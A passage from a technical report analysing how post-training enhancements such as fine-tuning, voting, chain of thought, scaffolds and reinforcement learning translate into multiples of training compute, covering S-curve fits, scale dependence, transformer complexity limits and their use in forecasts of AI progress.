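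The largest PaLM was undertrained, which inflates the lower bound. If a well-proportioned model could have matched it with two to four times less compute, the bound on MATH would fall from 67 to between 17 and 34, still well above 8. The bound on OCWCourses is also 67, but it is much less secure because Minerva beats the largest PaLM there by only one or two problems.

The straight-line method that gave Davidson and colleagues their implausible figures for MATH also gave multiples for fine-tuning alone of 67 on OCWCourses and 5 on MMLU-STEM. With voting added, those multiples rose to 2,400 and 12. Dividing the multiple with voting by the one without gives a multiple for voting of about 700 on MATH, 36 on OCWCourses, 1.2 on GSM8K and 2.4 on MMLU-STEM.

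Recalculating the multiples from the published scores gives nearly the same results for the 8-billion-parameter model in seven of the eight cases (four tests, each with and without voting). The exception is fine-tuning on GSM8K, where the straight line gives 2.4 instead of 5. If 2.4 is right, the multiple for voting on GSM8K is 2.7, and the unusually low 1.2 is a mistake.

The very high figures come mostly from the straight line. Over a 67-fold range of compute, PaLM went from 1.5 to only 8.8 percent on MATH, about 4 points for each order of magnitude (OOM). On a line that shallow, the 25.4 percent that Minerva reached with voting lies far beyond any training run. But PaLM was still on the flat lower part of an S-curve. Fitting an S-curve from 0 to 100 percent to the same three PaLM scores gives very different multiples:

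| Test | Fine-tuning, straight line (published) | Fine-tuning, S-curve | Adding voting, straight line (published) | Adding voting, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 200 | 700 | 5 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 50 | 36 | 4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

With the S-curve, the value of voting differs between the tests by a factor of about 2 instead of about 600. Even that difference may come from the number of votes rather than from skill, because Lewkowycz and colleagues took 256 votes per problem on MATH, 100 on GSM8K, 64 on OCWCourses and 16 on MMLU-STEM. The value of fine-tuning still differs by a factor of about 40, down from 340.

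The S-curve figures are also rough. Each curve fits two free parameters to three points, and the figures for MATH still extrapolate beyond the largest PaLM. The curve for MMLU-STEM starts at zero, but it should start near 25 percent, the score for guessing on this multiple-choice test. However, the S-curve figures agree with the bounds that need no curve. On these four tests, voting behaved roughly like one multiple of training compute, and fine-tuning did not.

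The fine-tuning data is a plausible reason. MATH problems are written in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and Minerva's fine-tuning text preserved that notation. PaLM's ordinary pretraining text was already suitable for GSM8K's everyday word problems.

### Scores that rise together

The best argument for a common scale is that AI models differ mostly in how good they are overall. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If skills were largely separate, the correlation between different categories, such as coding and mathematics, would be much lower.

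*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies a method from the study of human intelligence to AI models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor behind performance on all of them. Krakauer treated AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. All 28 pairwise correlations among the eight benchmarks were positive, with a mean of 0.82.

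He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90 percent of the variation. In people, it typically explains 40 to 60 percent.

Enhancements also tend to help broadly. Minerva's fine-tuning raised all four scores, and reasoning models did better than others on about nine in ten of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared. A better overall score alone is a fairly good predictor that a new model will be better at most things.

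However, the correlations would be high even if the multiples were very uneven. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested nine systems, made up of PaLM, Minerva and Minerva with voting, each in three sizes. Across these systems, the rank correlation between MATH and GSM8K is 0.82, higher than Epoch AI's median, although fine-tuning was worth about 40 times as much compute on one test as on the other. A correlation shows that two scores rise together, but the common-scale assumption is about how far each one rises.

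The range of release dates raises the correlations further. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test, because later models have more training compute and better methods of every kind. Its data for METR's time horizons, for instance, covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

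### The second component

Soon after Google released Gemini 3, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied component analysis to the data behind the Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component accounted for about half the variation, a much smaller share than Krakauer found with five benchmarks. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, so it amounts to an average. The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

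The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, doing office work in a simulated company or building a factory in a video game. It gave negative weights to two tests of understanding images and video and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the models with the highest values were all from Anthropic, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Those with the lowest values were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

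The component therefore tracks how developers trained their models, and the obvious interpretation is that Anthropic concentrated on agents and coding. It does not separate models with an enhancement from those without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, is near the top, and GPT-5, which had it, is at the bottom. The component is also close to the limit of what the data can show.

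Two choices in the method probably made the data look more one-dimensional. For models with several reasoning settings, Epoch AI kept only the best score on each benchmark, which removes the difference between short and long thinking. It also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which makes similar models look more alike. Both choices are reasonable for a general index, but they make the analysis a weak test of whether an enhancement changes a model's profile.

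Krakauer looked for a change over time using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that a second factor had appeared, separating tests that reward a long search for the answer from tests that reward broad recall.

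One would expect this if reasoning training broke the common scale, but the later period contains only four models. With so few, a strong first or second component can appear by chance, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm two factors. His description of the second factor also relies partly on GPQA, which was not one of the four benchmarks.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

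The two worlds produce similar benchmark tables but have different implications for the multiples. In a deep world, a single enhancement could have one g across tasks. In a contingent world, it would help only with the tasks it was designed for. A developer's whole package of improvements over a year might still look like one multiple, because it includes something for every task. A common scale could then describe the difference between two generations of models fairly well, but not the effect of any one technique.

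Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks may be stronger evidence, but developers might spend as much even if the training carried over well to other tasks. It suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer trained for. Outsiders would struggle to choose such a test because they don't know what the training data contained.

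### Gains that change with scale

The other requirement is that g stay the same as models grow. Most of the evidence concerns pretraining methods, where researchers can train many small models and compare their losses. Gundlach and colleagues call a method scale-invariant if its CEG stays constant as compute changes and scale-dependent if its CEG varies.

A short derivation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that, above the floor that no model can beat, the loss falls as A·C^-a with the old method and as A′·C^-a′ with the new one. Let f be the factor of compute that the new method saves. Setting the old loss at compute C equal to the new loss at compute C/f gives

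$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/a'} C^{\,1-a/a'}.$$

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one from which they had removed four later refinements, such as newer ways of encoding word order. The two had nearly identical scaling exponents, so the refinements are worth about the same multiple at any scale they tested. Most of the single changes were worth less than a factor of 2. The LSTM, an older design, had a smaller exponent than the transformer, so the transformer's multiple over it changes with scale.

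Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes figures from an earlier version of their paper, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. These figures fit an advantage that grows roughly as the cube root of compute. The advantage would grow this way if LSTM loss fell as C^-0.06 and transformer loss as C^-0.09, where C is compute.

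A better balance between model size and the amount of training text also helps more at larger scale, because the older advice was further from the optimum for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that algorithmic improvements up to 2023 had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3,360 for a run of about 10^22 FLOP, but perhaps by only 20 for a run of 10^16. They attribute 88 percent of the larger figure, measured in orders of magnitude, to the transformer and the better balance.

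The extrapolation starts from very small models. An LSTM with better-tuned settings might also have scaled better. Even so, the same set of methods clearly has no single multiple.

Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* His team at the University of Chicago trained a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found that three methods that help at any scale were together worth about 3.5 times the compute. By contrast, the estimates in the team's survey of earlier papers were 10 to 50 times or more for methods that need large scale.

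The experiment is weaker evidence for scale dependence than the conclusion suggests, because the team used one model size and sorted the methods mainly by what others had reported. One of the three methods, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing FLOP, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so part of the 3.5 may be saved time.

Even a single method can be hard to classify. Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts design as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two papers that instead found that the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size conflict. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

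### Scale and post-training

These results don't carry over directly to enhancements applied after pretraining. Gundlach et al. and Josephson both exclude reasoning training and scaffolds, and they measure loss, which long chains of thought do not lower.

Forethought thinks it likely that reasoning training depends strongly on scale. Small models rarely solve hard problems, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reward. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues fit this view. But Forethought calls the evidence inconclusive and says a clean experiment would be hard to design. Reasoning training comes last, after choices about data and earlier training that also affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on unfamiliar problems, for which there is no agreed measure.

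Evidence on the other enhancements is mixed. Chain-of-thought prompting helped large PaLM models more than small ones, and Toolformer's method mostly failed on very small models. In Anthropic's models, however, Davidson and colleagues found that the benefit of chain of thought did not noticeably grow between 52 and 175 billion parameters on seven of eight tests. With other techniques too, a model may need a minimum size to use an enhancement at all, with the gain changing slowly after that.

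The Minerva results don't establish whether the gain from fine-tuning depends on model size. On GSM8K, fine-tuning added 12 points to the smallest of the three PaLM models, 19 to the middle one and 2 to the largest. But Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the largest on only 26 billion tokens, compared with 164 billion for the smallest, so its smaller gain may reflect too little fine-tuning rather than its size.

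Villalobos and Atkinson describe three ways in which a trade of inference compute for training compute can change with scale, and each corresponds to a different behavior of g:

- The range of the trade stays constant when models are far from perfect performance, as in ordinary language modeling.
- The range shrinks as models approach the ceiling of a task, as in Hex.
- The range grows when a program can check unlimited attempts, as with AlphaCode, because larger models explore more useful solutions with each new attempt.

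They doubt that the growth in the last case continues, since Minerva's accuracy levelled off after enough attempts.

Scale dependence also affects comparisons between enhancements, because the multiples in the survey by Davidson and colleagues come from models of different sizes. If gains typically grow with scale, a technique tested on a large model will appear better than an equally good one tested on a small model.

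### Combining enhancements

Developers use many enhancements at once, so the total gain depends on how the individual gains combine. Multiplying them soon gives totals that are hard to believe. Four enhancements, each worth 5 to 30 times the training compute, would together be worth 625 to 810,000 times. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the true total is much lower for enhancements aimed at the same task, but they found few papers that measured enhancements both separately and together.

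In pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. That is about two-thirds of the predicted orders of magnitude. Forethought quotes an even larger shortfall from the earlier version, where refinements to the transformer should have been worth 3.5 times the compute but were worth only 1.3. A likely reason is that several refinements fix the same weakness, which can be fixed only once.

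The largest PaLM gives one complete comparison of post-training enhancements, with fine-tuning and voting tested separately and together on GSM8K. The plain model scored 56.5 percent, fine-tuning alone raised this to 58.8, voting alone to 74.4 and both together to 78.5. On the S-curve used above, fine-tuning was worth 1.1 times the compute, voting 2.7 times and the combination 3.6 times, slightly more than the 3.0 from multiplying the separate gains. The straight line gives the same pattern, with a product of 5.1 and a combined gain of 5.9. This is a single test on which fine-tuning gained very little, so it mainly shows that the combined gain does not always fall short of the product.

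Most published results don't include all four scores. For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues added six techniques one after another to a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. Three of the steps raised the score and three lowered it slightly. They tested each technique only on top of the earlier ones, so the results don't show how much each would have changed the score alone or whether the separate gains would multiply to the total.

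Villalobos and Atkinson expected techniques that work in the same way to combine badly, such as tree search and repeated sampling, which both run the model many times. In the game Hex, they found that tree search combines well with a technique that works differently, training a smaller model on more data. Together, the two techniques could trade training compute against inference compute over a range close to the sum of their separate ranges in orders of magnitude, as it should be if the ranges multiply fully.

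The estimated ceiling of 2 to 3 OOM for combinations is a judgment based on a few techniques, not a measurement, and it assumes that adding a third technique would usually achieve little. It covers trades between training and inference compute, so it doesn't limit what fine-tuning or reasoning training can add. It also doesn't apply to tasks whose answers are easy to check, where the estimated range might reach 6 OOM or more.

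If the multiples combined predictably, one could forecast how much a model will improve after its release, which would help in judging the risk from a published or stolen model. One attempt extended the estimates by Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time, but it yielded only very rough rates that depended on guessed parameters and an undefined "average task". The forecast needs an average because the multiples differ between tasks, and the result depends on which tasks are included.

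Combining gains over several years raises another problem, because an old gain counts towards today's total only if the technique still helps today's models on today's tasks. Suppose one improvement triples the efficiency of training for grammar, a second does so for arithmetic and a third for programming. Multiplying them gives 27, but training has not become 27 times as efficient for any task.

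Some gains also shrink as models grow. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the training text helps at small scale but helps less as compute increases, until not filtering works best. A filtering gain measured on a small model would then disappear in a large training run. By contrast, the transformer and the better balance between model size and amount of training text have become more valuable as training runs grew, so a total that uses their early multiples would be too low.

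## What more pretraining cannot supply

On some tasks, no amount of extra pretraining would let a model match the enhanced model's score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then undefined, not just very high.

### Scores that stay flat

The simplest case is a fact more recent than the training text, such as who won a later election. A larger model may guess better because it knows more about the candidates, but its score levels off at what good guessing can achieve. Newer text would supply the answer, but the CEG compares post-training improvements only with more pretraining on the same kind of data.

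The same goes for acting in the world, as with the agent that synthesized chemicals. Davidson and colleagues also cite Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft by writing code for its actions and saving useful code in a library. A model on its own can't take any action in the game.

Running code is a less clear case. A large model can often work out what a short program prints, so more pretraining helps up to a point. But it can't follow a program through a billion steps without running it.

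A fitted line can produce an enormous CEG even when more compute doesn't raise the score, because the formula divides by the slope in the exponent. Suppose the true slope is zero but noise makes the fitted slope half a point per order of magnitude of compute. The noise would then give an enhancement that adds 30 points a CEG of 10^60.

Benchmarks can also hide this limit when they mix questions about events after the training text ends with ordinary ones. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions are about such events. A model without search gets 40 of the other 80 right and none of the 20. With search, it also answers 15 of the 20, for a total of 55. If the score on the 80 older questions follows the toy S-curve from earlier in the report, a model without search would need 3.4 times the compute to get 55 of them right. The CEG of search is therefore 3.4, although the larger model still can't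 answer any recent question. If search also helped with older questions and raised the total to 82, the CEG would be undefined, because a model without search can't score above 80.

### Answering in one pass

A model can also have all the information it needs but too few steps to work out the answer. Transformers process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so when it answers immediately, it can do only about 96 rounds of work in sequence.

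Suppose the input is a list of one-way streets, and the question is whether a driver can get from A to B. Checking whether a particular street exists takes one look at the list. Finding a route means combining many checks, and the streets worth checking depend on which junctions the driver can already reach.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, describes this difference using circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from input to output. Three classes of problems matter here:

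- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a depth that stays the same however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length. Looking up one street is in AC0.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count, which AC0 circuits can't.
- NL contains the problems that a program can solve while remembering only a few positions in the input, provided that it always guesses the right next move when there is one. Route-finding is in NL because a driver who guesses well only has to remember the current junction.

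A very simple circuit can turn any problem in NL into a route-finding problem. If TC0 circuits could find routes, they could therefore solve everything in NL. Most complexity theorists believe they can't, but nobody has proved it.

At least in the standard mathematical models of transformers, a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results agree on this. The limit holds even for ideal parameters, so more training cannot lift it for a given number of layers.

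### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a chain of thought, it runs all its layers again for every token and can use the earlier tokens as notes. In 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that this lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve otherwise. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how the gain depends on the length of the chain. For an input of length n and a chain of t tokens, they proved that

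$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n).$$

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with such a chain. TIME(t) is the set a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and SPACE is the set it can solve with the given amount of memory. In the proof of the left-hand side, the transformer imitates the machine, writing one token for each step. The table shows what follows for chains of different lengths.

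| Length of chain | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Checking whether one street exists |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No known gain |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Following a ball under five cups through a list of swaps |
| Proportional to n² | Route-finding, among others | Checking whether a driver can get from A to B |
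| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n | Solving systems of linear equations |

The second row uses a later and tighter result by the same two researchers. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a chain of T tokens is enough for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Without a chain, and with numbers stored at a fixed precision, their transformers could solve only problems in AC0. They also trained transformers on tasks where each result depends on the one before, such as repeatedly squaring a number, and found that chains of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

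The extra power comes from doing more steps in sequence, and the steps don't have to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer running its layers in a loop can do any deterministic computation a chain of thought can, in the same number of steps.

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered design. They note that the longest chains in the table are probably impractical, which also explains why running code helps. In their construction, a model imitating a program writes one token per step, while an ordinary processor runs billions of steps a second. A model with a code tool can therefore use a result that it could never have reached by writing out the steps.

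### Training a model to imitate its scaffold

A scaffold also adds sequential steps by calling the model repeatedly. Developers would save compute if they could train the model to do the same work in one run. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested when this works. They recorded everything a model did in a scaffold and trained a "student" model on the records. The student then had to match the model and its scaffold (the "teacher") on its own.

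The first experiments used two small tasks. In one, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, in which every opening bracket must have a matching closing one. The other is Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box onto a target in a five-by-five grid. Each task also had a less familiar version, with different bracket frequencies in the first and longer solutions in the second. The models had two layers and 680,000 parameters.

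One scaffold used backtracking. The model proposed a next step, and a verifier estimated the model's chance of finishing correctly before and after that step. If the chance fell from 80 to 20 percent, for example, the scaffold undid the step 75 percent of the time. The other scaffold used A* search, a standard method that keeps a list of positions and always continues from the one that looks closest to a solution. The model narrowed the choice to two moves at each position.

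Students the same size as the model in the scaffold never matched the teacher. Those that learned only from the records did worse than the original model without a scaffold. Those that started from the original model and learned from a mixture of records and ordinary examples did about as well as the original model without a scaffold. Training them longer, giving them 20 times as many records or changing the mixture made little difference.

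Gai and colleagues then closed the gap, or part of it, in three ways:

- **Larger students.** With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest students overtook the teacher on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 to 13 percentage points as the students grew, but none caught up, although the largest had more than eight times as many parameters as the teacher's model.
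- **A simpler scaffold.** This one deleted the last four brackets whenever a verifier spotted a mistake, and the model wrote them again. On familiar strings, the original model got 94.7 percent right, the teacher with a perfect verifier 99.6 percent and the best student 97.0 percent. On unfamiliar ones, the figures were 65.0, 87.3 and 68.0 percent.
- **A longer chain of thought.** The researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with 20 operations and varied how many steps of the solution it learned to write out. Its accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, where it caught up with a scaffold that checked each step.

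The researchers say the student of the simpler scaffold recovered the teacher's accuracy on familiar strings. It recovered only about half of the perfect verifier's gain on those strings, and about an eighth on unfamiliar ones.

Some of the gap comes from the verifier rather than the repeated calls. In the arithmetic task, the scaffold checked each step against the correct solution, which the student never saw at test time. In some of the backtracking tests, the verifier had the model finish the puzzle 1,000 times from each position and counted the successes. One would expect a larger gap when the teacher has a source of correct answers or does thousands of times as much work.

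### The theorem and the mathematics test

To explain the gap, Gai and colleagues proved a theorem about route-finding. A scaffold can determine whether a route exists by querying the model only about whether individual streets exist. It keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and extends the list until it finds no new ones, which takes at most N² queries for N junctions. But unless TC0 contains all of NL, no student with a fixed number of layers can solve every route-finding problem from the full list of streets, even with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to log N.

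The proof relies on there being few possible short chains. With ten possible symbols and a chain of log₂ n tokens, there are only about n^3.3 different chains. A wide, shallow circuit can check them all at once, so a transformer with a chain this short is still within TC0.

The scaffold in the theorem does nearly all the work. The model only looks up streets, which an ordinary program could also do. The theorem therefore shows that a search program can do something a transformer can't do in one pass, but it doesn't show that combining the two gives more than the program alone. In real scaffolds, the model's part is much harder to replace.

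The researchers also tested a more realistic scaffold. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote several solutions to a competition problem, then combined groups of them into new solutions until one was left. The model solved about 31 percent of 500 problems alone and 43.6 percent with 85 calls per problem. The scaffolded teacher kept improving as the number of calls grew, but a student of the same size, answering in a single run, levelled off near 36 percent.

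Most of the students in this test used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Raising the rank, which sets the number of added parameters, improved results by only 2.2 percentage points, and fine-tuning all the original parameters helped little more. After a switch to a model with 4 billion parameters, the student outperformed its teacher.

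The larger student has about 2.4 times as many parameters. If both models saw the same amount of text, a scaffold that the smaller student couldn't imitate was worth at most about 2.4 times the training compute in this experiment. That isn't quite a CEG, because the 4-billion-parameter student also learned from the scaffold's records. The researchers used a small four-call scaffold for their other fine-tuning checks, so the larger student may have overtaken that scaffold rather than the 85-call version.

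Long records are a separate obstacle to training a student model. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write Olympiad proofs, did not improve beyond the margin of error when given five to seven calls instead of one. It clearly improved with 40 calls, but the full record was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once, so a student couldn't be trained on all of it. The test used 300 problems and a single run, and the researchers didn't train a student.

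### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem supports the idea that a scaffold adds something no multiple of compute can supply, but this support is limited in three ways. The theorem depends on an unproved conjecture. It concerns the worst case, so a student could fail on a few unusual maps and do well on all the others. It also applies only in the limit, as the maps grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed.

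For maps of any given size, a large enough model can find the routes. Gai and colleagues cite a proof that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's size. Each round of computation can double the length of the routes found so far, so ten doublings cover any route among 1,000 junctions and 20 cover a million. In principle, current models have enough layers for that. Repeatedly squaring a number is harder, because nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

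The theorem also has little bearing on reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens. For an input of 10,000 tokens, log₂ n is only about 13, so their chains are too long for the theorem's limit to apply. However, the known construction for route-finding needs a number of tokens proportional to n², which would be around 100 million for this input.

The experiments are closer to practice, and in most of them a larger model did match the scaffold. C′ therefore probably exists at these sizes, but it depends on how long or difficult the problem is. As problems get longer, the student has to grow, while the scaffold can make more calls. A scaffold would then have a modest multiple on short problems and a very large one on long problems, contrary to the assumption that one number describes it. The multiple would be undefined only for problems of unlimited length.

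### Post-training as elicitation

Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, argues instead in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training mostly extracts and strengthens useful behavior the base model already has. He compares a model to a Formula 1 car. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then improve the aerodynamics during the season, and the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert's team raised the average score of OLMoE, an open model, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

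His best evidence is how little data reasoning training needs. Developers used to teach models mathematics with millions of worked solutions, up to 14.3 million in one dataset. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems gives much better results. That is too little material to teach mathematics from scratch, so the model must have learned most of it in pretraining.

Lambert disagrees with an earlier version of this idea, which held that post-training changes only a model's style. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, for example, can also raise scores on tests of logic. He accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know whether a skill is really new and that, for now, bringing out existing skills is far more efficient.

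If he is right, pretraining supplied the abilities that post-training brings out, but more pretraining wouldn't necessarily bring them out by itself. A base model may be able to answer a question and still continue the text with another question, and a larger one may do the same. GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA fit this pattern. So an ability can come from pretraining even though the enhancement that brings it out has no defined CEG.

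### Whether reasoning training adds new abilities

Reasoning training is a good test of the elicitation view because the model learns only from grades on its own attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after such training. It uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. A high score at k = 1 means the model is reliable, while a high score at large k means it can solve many problems at least occasionally.

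A made-up example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a base model can solve 90 percent of the problems, with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt. Reasoning training produces a model that can solve 70 percent of them, with a 60 percent chance on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 42 percent and the base model 4.5 percent. The base model catches up after about 30 attempts, and after 100 it has solved 89 percent of the problems and the trained model 70 percent.

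Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every benchmark they tried, with Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for math problems with images. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

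The researchers also checked some objections. A model might reach a correct answer by luck, so they read the reasoning for the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. Of 25 such problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. Another objection was that the trained model's answers might be less varied. The researchers made its choice of tokens more random, but the base model still did better.

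On a competition-mathematics test, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach. The training replaces repeated attempts and a checker, so its CEG is high for a model that answers once and can fall below 1 for a model that answers hundreds of times. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in chess when they allowed 16 attempts at each puzzle.

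Learning from a stronger model, by contrast, added new ability. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on solutions by its much larger R1 did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. The new ability came from R1, which had been pretrained with far more compute.

The results come from fairly small models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning. Giving the models 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 helped slightly but didn't change the outcome. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change it.

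NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested longer training, using about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Models in long runs tend to settle on a narrow set of answers and stop exploring. To prevent this, the researchers penalized the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. They report average gains of 14.7 percent on mathematics, 13.9 percent on programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

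These gains don't refute Yue and colleagues, because NVIDIA's scores measure the chance of success on a single attempt, which both sides expect to improve. The starting model had also already learned from a stronger one. The largest gain partly supports the elicitation view. On the easier puzzles, the starting model often failed because it put its answers in the wrong format, and training fixed this. On harder types of puzzle, it often made little progress, which the researchers attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

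*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also argues that reinforcement learning constrains language models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum.

The difference between bringing out an ability and adding one also shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises that to 99 percent, the model succeeds 37 percent of the time. Under pass@k, the base model could already do the task given enough attempts, but it would be unlikely to succeed even once in the one or two thousand that Yue and colleagues allowed at most.

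## How the multiples are used in forecasts and compute limits

Forecasters often estimate how fast AI is improving by multiplying the growth in training compute by the gains from better methods, and some include a multiple for post-training. Legal limits on training compute may not account for post-training, since a model can stay under the limit during training and gain abilities from later enhancements.

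### Adding post-training to a forecast

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse multiply three yearly rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better pretraining methods have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together they raise effective compute more than tenfold a year. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements add another factor of 3 a year, which brings the total to more than 30-fold a year.

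Including post-training as the third factor cuts the time for effective compute to grow a millionfold from 5.3 years to 3.7. If post-training instead brings a single tenfold gain, it takes 4.4 years. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the size of one improvement, but a forecast needs a rate, so the forecaster has to assume that developers will keep finding new enhancements as good as the old ones. Davidson and colleagues expected tools, fine-tuning data and agents to keep improving. They thought majority voting and picking the best of several answers might be one-time gains, because there may not be much better ways to choose an answer.

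MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply the rate to the past. They estimate that effective compute from pretraining grew between 100,000-fold and a millionfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that post-training brings the total closer to ten-million-fold. The extra factor of about 20 is Anthropic's rate of threefold a year, compounded over the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nobody measured that factor on the models, so the total isn't evidence for the rate.

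They then convert effective compute into a number of AI researchers. As models become more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of a model with a given ability. Allowing for growth in the number of chips, they estimate that the research done by AI could grow 25-fold a year, or 75-fold with post-training. The second figure is doubtful because many post-training gains come from longer reasoning. A model that thinks for ten times as long may give better answers, but fewer copies of it can run on the same chips, so a threefold gain of that kind shouldn't triple the number of copies.

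In a footnote, they caution that these multiples apply to small steps from where developers are now. Compute and better methods complement each other, so a gain in only one of them won't extrapolate over many orders of magnitude.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated post-training gains separately in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He projected about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from compute and another half from more efficient algorithms. He called the remaining gains "unhobbling" because he thought simple obstacles, such as having to answer without thinking first, keep a raw model from using abilities it already has. He judged these gains to be at least roughly as large as the other two but hard to put on the same scale, so his total in OOMs leaves them out.

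### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

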